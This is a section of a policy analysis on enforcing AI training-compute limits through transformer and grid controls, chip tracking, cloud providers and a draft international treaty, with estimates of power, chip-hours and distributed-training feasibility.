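Refusing a connection would be a heavy penalty because the developer may already have bought its chips. At the rental price in Newkirk and colleagues' model, a developer with 100,000 idle GPUs loses about $175 million worth of computing each month. That loss gives the developer a strong reason to register, but also to challenge the refusal in court.

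After the site opens, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner records each chip's work and lets inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unverified computing time is too little for a forbidden run. The 100,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier example provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 32 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to verify at least 87 percent of the site's chip-hours.

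Electricity meters can help inspectors check reported chip use. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a known data centre's energy consumption with the level its reports imply. If the owner reports that 60,000 chips were working in a given week, the site should have drawn about 130 MW. If the meter shows 200 MW, the extra 70 MW would be enough to run more than 32,000 additional chips. Idle chips would account for some of the difference, but inspectors could still use it to decide which site to investigate.

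Some penalties take effect much faster than others. If a regulator caught a developer breaking the rule in January 2027 and blocked a transformer order placed that month, the developer would lose capacity it expected in the middle of 2029, but its existing sites would keep running. Blocking orders is therefore almost useless against a training run in progress, though it could deter a developer that builds in phases and always has equipment on order for the next phase.

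Disconnecting a site cuts off its grid supply immediately. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring fails, and point out that an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. If the site had backup generators, an order to the utility would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to make sure the generators stayed off. The developer would still have the model's last saved state and could continue the run elsewhere unless the regulator had authority over the developer's other sites.

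Even an immediate penalty can stop a prohibited training run only if inspectors discover the run before it ends. A 216 MW site can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days with Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or in little more than two days with Rubin chips in 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors who visit quarterly would usually discover such a run after it had ended, when disconnecting the site would punish the developer but not prevent the training. To stop the run, the regulator would need continuous monitoring or advance notice of each large run.

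Disconnecting a site would also harm people other than its owner. The site may answer users' requests or host other companies' data as well as train models, and those customers would lose service although they had broken no rule. Suddenly removing a gigawatt of demand would leave the grid with too much generation, so the grid operator would probably want to reduce the site's power gradually. If the site stayed closed, other electricity customers might have to pay for grid equipment built to serve it. A regulator would do better to order the owner to stop the training run first, and to disconnect the site only if the owner refuses.

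### Equipment, chips and cloud providers

Governments could also enforce a compute rule through the supply of AI chips or through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. The providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they run, and deny service to those that break the rules.

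| | Electrical equipment | AI chips | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to training | Limits a site's power, whatever its use | Limits computing speed, whatever its use | Can probably recognise training and measure its compute |
| Firms to watch | Many manufacturers and utilities | A handful at key stages of production | About nine very large providers, plus smaller ones |
| Speed | Years for orders, minutes for disconnection | Often a year or more for orders, with little effect on installed chips | Almost immediate for a single customer |
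| Side effects | Checks on other buyers, lost service for a site's users | Checks on other users of AI chips | Loss of privacy, customers moving abroad |
| Main gap | Small sites and on-site power | Smuggled and untracked chips | Developers that own their computers |

Cloud providers are closest to the activity that the law regulates. Heim and colleagues find that most providers could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, and how much compute the run has used, from information they already hold, such as billing records and basic data on hardware use. Without access to the customer's code and data, they could not tell what data the customer trains on or whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities. A provider can also stop one customer's work and leave the rest of the data centre running, which a utility usually cannot do.

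Some frontier developers own their data centres, which weakens this approach. SpaceXAI at Colossus 2 and Meta at Prometheus would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues argue that the duties should also cover internal use, so that a developer cannot escape them by not counting itself as a customer. The regulator would still want independent evidence, and the utility is one of the few outside companies with a continuous record of the site's activity. Electrical controls may be most useful at such sites.

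Chips have the most concentrated supply chain. It depends on ASML, TSMC and three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). A regulator could watch these firms far more easily than the world's transformer factories and utilities. However, chips are small, which makes them much easier to smuggle than large transformers. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

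Blocking chip orders can also be slow. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) lists GPUs among the data-centre components that often take more than a year to arrive. Chips already in use would keep working unless they had a secure remote shutdown mechanism. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected such mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop.

The three approaches could be used together. A cloud provider or developer could report what its chips are doing, chip records could show how many it has, and a meter could show whether the site uses more power than the reported activity would need. If only one were available, electrical equipment would be the weakest choice for enforcing a threshold in FLOP, because it shows the least about training and controls on it would affect the largest number of unrelated buyers.

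### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips

In an appendix on international agreements, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track AI chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. A government that already had the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them at one location. That many H100s would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW, so the extra load might not stand out. A government could also spread a large training run over several such locations. Newer chips may need distinctive liquid cooling, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined government could disguise it.

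They add that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. If states had to declare every medium-sized data centre, they would have to include classified government networks, which they would be reluctant to open to foreign inspectors. Even if states agreed, the inspectors would spend their visits looking for AI chips. Chip production is also easier to monitor, since fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the relevant chips.

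Epoch AI's data lend some support to this view. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but only 15 percent to particular facilities. Epoch AI more recently estimated that its database of sites covers about 46 percent of computing capacity, which is a different measure. A thorough search would find more, because Epoch AI has looked only for large sites. Chip tracking also has limits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not linked to an owner, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

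Scher and Thiergart give electricity and heat a smaller role. Intelligence agencies could analyse the power grid, among other sources, to look for undeclared sites. Searching for sites might work if the agreement covered only those with more than about 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would need about 60 MW by their figure, and one with as many Blackwell chips would need 108 MW. Large transformers begin to appear at sites of about this size, so equipment records could add useful evidence.

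Their argument concerns agreements between rival governments, each of which might spend billions of dollars on deception. They accept that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. A company cannot easily hide a large load from the utility that supplies it, and the company's employees can report it to the authorities. The scheme above is therefore more likely to work within one country than as a way for the United States and China to check on each other.

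### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

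It mainly controls groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Six Blackwell chips have roughly that capacity and need about 13 kW, which is too little for any electrical record to identify a group at the limit. Each country would have 120 days to move all larger groups into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Countries would not be allowed to split up their chips to stay below the limit.

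The supply-chain terms cover chips from fabrication to installation. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and of packaging, testing and assembly. Where monitoring was not possible, production would stop. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

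Verification at declared facilities would be continuous. Methods would include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to check that it matches the records. If these methods could not show that the hardware was not being used for forbidden activity, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

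The treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must give access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The council also decides by consensus whether a country has broken the treaty, so either could block a finding against itself and avoid penalties. If the council does find a violation, its options include extra monitoring, sanctions and making the country give up AI hardware.

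Electrical equipment has a minor place in the treaty. The treaty's definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, so the rules on switching off and surrendering hardware cover them. But the definition concerns computer hardware and probably does not extend to a substation transformer. The controls on sales cover only chips and the machines that make them, so a country outside the treaty could keep buying transformers and turbines freely.

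Scher and colleagues propose monitoring electricity use to look for hidden sites. They suggest that inspectors might, for example, visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. They rate power monitoring as less useful for a government searching its own territory than for countries checking each other, since a government can demand reports and sales records at home.

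The treaty would also ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Without such a ban, the government would have to keep lowering any megawatt limit, which would bring more factories, hospitals and universities under a rule meant for AI developers.

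## What equipment controls cannot reach

Controls on transformers and grid connections have the most effect on large new sites in the country that imposes them. They have much less effect on computers that already have power, training runs that use several sites at once, and developers abroad. Better algorithms also reduce the electricity needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit in megawatts weakens unless the government keeps lowering it.

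### Computers that already have power

If a government blocked every new transformer order, existing sites would keep running, and they have far more computing capacity than one frontier training run needs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW cluster with about as much computing capacity as all the AI chips in use in late 2025. In 100 days, the cluster could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest training run of any model at that time. A run of Grok 4's size therefore needed about 1 percent of the world's AI chips for 100 days.

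Today's largest runs are probably bigger than Grok 4's. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, a frontier run in late November 2026 would be about nine times the size of Grok 4's. It would need about 640 MW for 100 days on Blackwell chips, using 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilisation. That is about 3 percent of the 20.4 GW at the sites in Epoch AI's database, or slightly more if many of those sites have older chips. The run would also use a little over half of the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, which number 550,000 according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

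The best reply is that this spare capacity would not last long if runs kept growing. At fivefold growth a year, frontier runs would outgrow Colossus 2 in the spring of 2027. Even if one developer could combine every site in the database, runs would outgrow the total in early 2029. A freeze on new equipment would start to limit training between those dates. Sites already under construction and new chips at old sites would delay both dates. In 8-bit arithmetic, replacing Blackwell chips with Rubin chips would roughly triple what a site can compute with the same electrical transformers, allowing about eight more months of growth.

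A regulator also does not have to rely on new orders. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing capacity. Officials could register and meter these sites through their existing grid connections. Barnett is less confident about the rest of the world's chips, and considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. If governments did not trust the monitoring at all, they could still switch chips off, but they would lose the economic benefit of running existing models.

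Equipment controls have even less effect on models that are already trained. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. The parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

### Training across several sites

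In the usual method of training across sites, each site holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of a batch of training data. It calculates how the parameters should change, the sites combine their results, and every copy makes the same update. The sites do this after every batch, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. The time for one exchange is roughly:

**exchange time = signal delay + (model size ÷ link bandwidth)**

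Epoch AI applied this to a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and process a batch about every five seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is about 1,150 trillion bits. A link that carries 6,000 trillion bits per second would transfer that in 0.19 seconds, and the signal delay over 4,800 km of fibre would add 0.024 seconds. The exchange would therefore take less than 5 percent of the time per batch, and a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

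Nobody has shown a link that fast between distant data centres. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The infrastructure company WhiteFiber (2026) reached 111 trillion bits per second over 83 km in its own test, so Epoch AI's design would need more than 50 such links in parallel. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to join sites, but that delay over long distances remains a problem.

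Other methods reduce how much data the sites exchange. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. This cuts traffic about 500-fold, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same computation. Epoch AI finds that splitting training across eight groups of chips instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 groups would need six times the compute to match a run at a single site.

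A newer version also stops one slow or broken site from delaying the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and continues without the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a system split into eight groups kept 80 percent of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 40 percent for a conventional system that can drop failed machines. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. The paper reports that models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

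In the largest demonstrations and projects, either big companies join their own data centres with dedicated fibre or smaller organisations pool computers over the internet. The table includes a volunteer run reported in Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) and two company projects, reported in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* and Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

| Run or project | Scale | Sites | Result or status | Source |
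|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 3,072 GPUs | Two, about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed | NVIDIA |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter model | Not stated | Four US regions, 2–5 billion bits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on such links | Douillard |
| Templar's 72-billion-parameter model | More than 70 contributors | Ordinary internet connections | Close to Llama 2 70B | Observer |
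| Fairwater | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Wisconsin and Atlanta, with more to follow | Linked, intended for single training jobs | Microsoft |
| Prometheus | About 1 GW planned | Several buildings in Ohio | First stage already used for training | Hardwareluxx |

Fairwater matters for equipment controls mainly because of its size. The Atlanta site alone has the computing capacity of about 769,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has laid or bought 120,000 miles of fibre for the network and says it had to spread the work over distant locations because of the availability of land and power. It has not said how large a single training run the linked sites have completed.

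In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Templar's result was close to that of a model Meta released in 2023. The compute of internet-based runs has grown about 20-fold a year. At that rate, they would catch up in five or six years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU's threshold but only 4 percent of Grok 4's compute.

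Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI much, because developers can find a few hundred megawatts in many places more easily than 10 GW in one. It cites an estimate that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their power use during about 22 hours a year. This is a good argument that no single grid connection has to limit a training run, but a weaker one that equipment won't. All 23 sites in the design are above 200 MW, and Epoch AI reports that American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests of that size. Building near power stations with spare capacity might shorten the wait, but each site would still need a substation.

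Splitting a run across sites also does not reduce the number of transformers needed. A single 10 GW campus would need 106 transformers of 100 MVA each, plus a spare. If 23 equal sites shared the same load, each would need five and a spare, or 138 in total. A developer that used DiLoCo across eight sites would also need about 50% more computation to reach the same result, which would require more chips or more time.

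The sites used for one large training run therefore still appear in equipment orders and utility records. A rule that counted linked sites together when they share an owner or user would cover projects like Fairwater. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across such sites from community projects, which are harder to detect and shut down. They argue that export controls remain relevant to both. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* expects governments to be able to keep track of who trains frontier models, but warns that reinforcement learning could make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones, and separate computers can generate those attempts with little communication.

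Researchers disagree about whether limits on communication would help with smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to restrict the data entering or leaving a group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that newer methods of large-scale training need about a hundredth of the bandwidth once required, which makes such restrictions less useful. It warns that if these training methods keep improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but accepts that a skilled adversary might defeat the traffic checks.

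### Developers in other countries

China is the most important test of a national rule because it already sells thousands of transformers a year to the United States, where they are scarce. China's grid is also growing quickly, while the American transmission network grew by only 3 percent over the past decade. Li reports in *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* that the state-owned State Grid Corporation plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years. An industry body expects more than 5 trillion yuan of investment nationwide, which is over $140 billion a year at about seven yuan to the dollar, or more than a third of what the world now spends on grids.

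Investment does not show how long Chinese data centres wait for a connection. Some of the money will pay for lines that carry wind and solar power from the north and north-west to cities in the east, so waits may differ a lot between regions. Li's summary says transformers often take more than three or four years to arrive in China, the United States and Europe, but the article gives waiting times only for the last two. China can plausibly connect sites faster, but the evidence is mostly about its manufacturing and investment.

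Chips are the main limit on Chinese developers, because American export controls restrict which high-end AI chips they can buy. Even Scher and colleagues' highest estimate of smuggled chips, 1 million H100s, is less than the capacity of Colossus 2. Chip controls therefore limit China much more than American controls on electrical equipment would. Equipment controls would slow American developers, who are already short of equipment, and barely affect Chinese ones.

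This is also the best reply to the worry that a national rule is pointless. Scher and Thiergart argue that if strong export controls and security preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. Because a country that holds back alone risks falling behind its rivals, Barnett is more doubtful that it can do so for long, and thinks lasting restraint would need international verification.

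American developers might also respond to a rule by building abroad. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, a one-year delay to a site with 100,000 GPUs means $2.1 billion of lost computing. If registration and inspection caused such a delay, developers would have a strong reason to choose a country without the rule. Chips are easy to ship, and a site used only for training doesn't have to be near its users.

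A developer that moved abroad would still need power there. European buyers generally wait more than 36 months for transformers rated at 245,000 to 420,000 volts, compared with an American average of 128 weeks (about 30 months). Moving is therefore most attractive where a country has spare grid capacity or can supply equipment from its own factories. The United States could also attach conditions to its chips wherever they go. Its November rule on remote access already does this for Chinese companies, but not for American developers that train abroad.

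Joint action by equipment-making countries would leave developers fewer places to build unregistered training sites. Hitachi Energy is based in Switzerland, Siemens Energy in Germany, GE Vernova in the United States, Mitsubishi Electric in Japan and Hyosung in South Korea. If those five governments refused to supply unregistered sites, a developer could not avoid the rule by moving to a country that buys its transformers from these companies. Participating countries would also not have to worry about their manufacturers losing orders to those of other members.

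Chinese manufacturers could still weaken an agreement that excludes China. Li describes them as experienced and keen to sell abroad, but held back in Europe and the United States by tariffs, certification and worries about supply security. Such an agreement would therefore work best where governments can already regulate sites directly, and worst in countries that are happy to buy Chinese equipment. Including China would largely solve this problem, but if China were willing to limit AI training, the two sides would do better to track chips than electrical equipment.

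### Falling compute needs

A limit in megawatts also weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett gives a range of estimates, from work by Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025) and Ho (2026), in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If chips and the length of the run stay the same, the power needed falls at the same rate:

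**power needed after t years = power needed today ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ**

The table applies this to a capability that takes 300 MW today. The middle row adds the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' performance per watt that Scher and Thiergart cite.

| Yearly fall in power needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, from algorithms alone | 100 MW | 33 MW | 11 MW |
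| 4.8-fold, with better chips | 63 MW | 13 MW | 2.7 MW |
| 60-fold, the highest estimate | 5 MW | 0.08 MW | 0.001 MW |

If a government set a fixed limit of 300 MW to prevent that capability, a developer could reach it two years later with a ninth of the permitted power, even on the lowest estimate. On the same estimate, the power required would fall from 300 MW to about 20 MW during the 128-week wait for a transformer. On the highest estimate, it would fall below the power of a single GB200 rack within two years. A rate that fast might not last, so the bottom row is more useful as a sign of how uncertain the estimates are than as a forecast.

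A fixed limit could still slow the most advanced developers. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined effect is equal to a 15-fold yearly increase in compute. With power fixed at 300 MW, developers could rely only on better algorithms and chips, which together are equal to a 4.8-fold yearly increase. A gain that would have taken one year would then take about 1.7 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but developers with less compute might run fewer experiments, which could slow that improvement.

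To keep a particular capability out of reach, the government would have to lower the limit every year. If the limit fell only threefold a year, it would reach 11 MW in the third year, close to the size below which software failed to find data centres in the satellite test Koopmanschap and Barten describe. By then the rule would cover hundreds of ordinary data centres. The controls' other weaknesses would get worse too. Less than five months of progress at the same threefold annual rate would make up for the efficiency lost by spreading a training run across eight groups of chips, and existing sites could support more powerful models without any new equipment.

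Barnett proposes restricting some AI research as well as computing power, and he thinks any pause of more than a few months would probably require this. Officials might interview researchers regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and the approach would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

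Some models also become more capable when they spend more computation on each answer, and a limit on training does not count that computation. If dangerous capabilities required a great deal of it, developers would still need large clusters, which regulators could monitor through their power supply.
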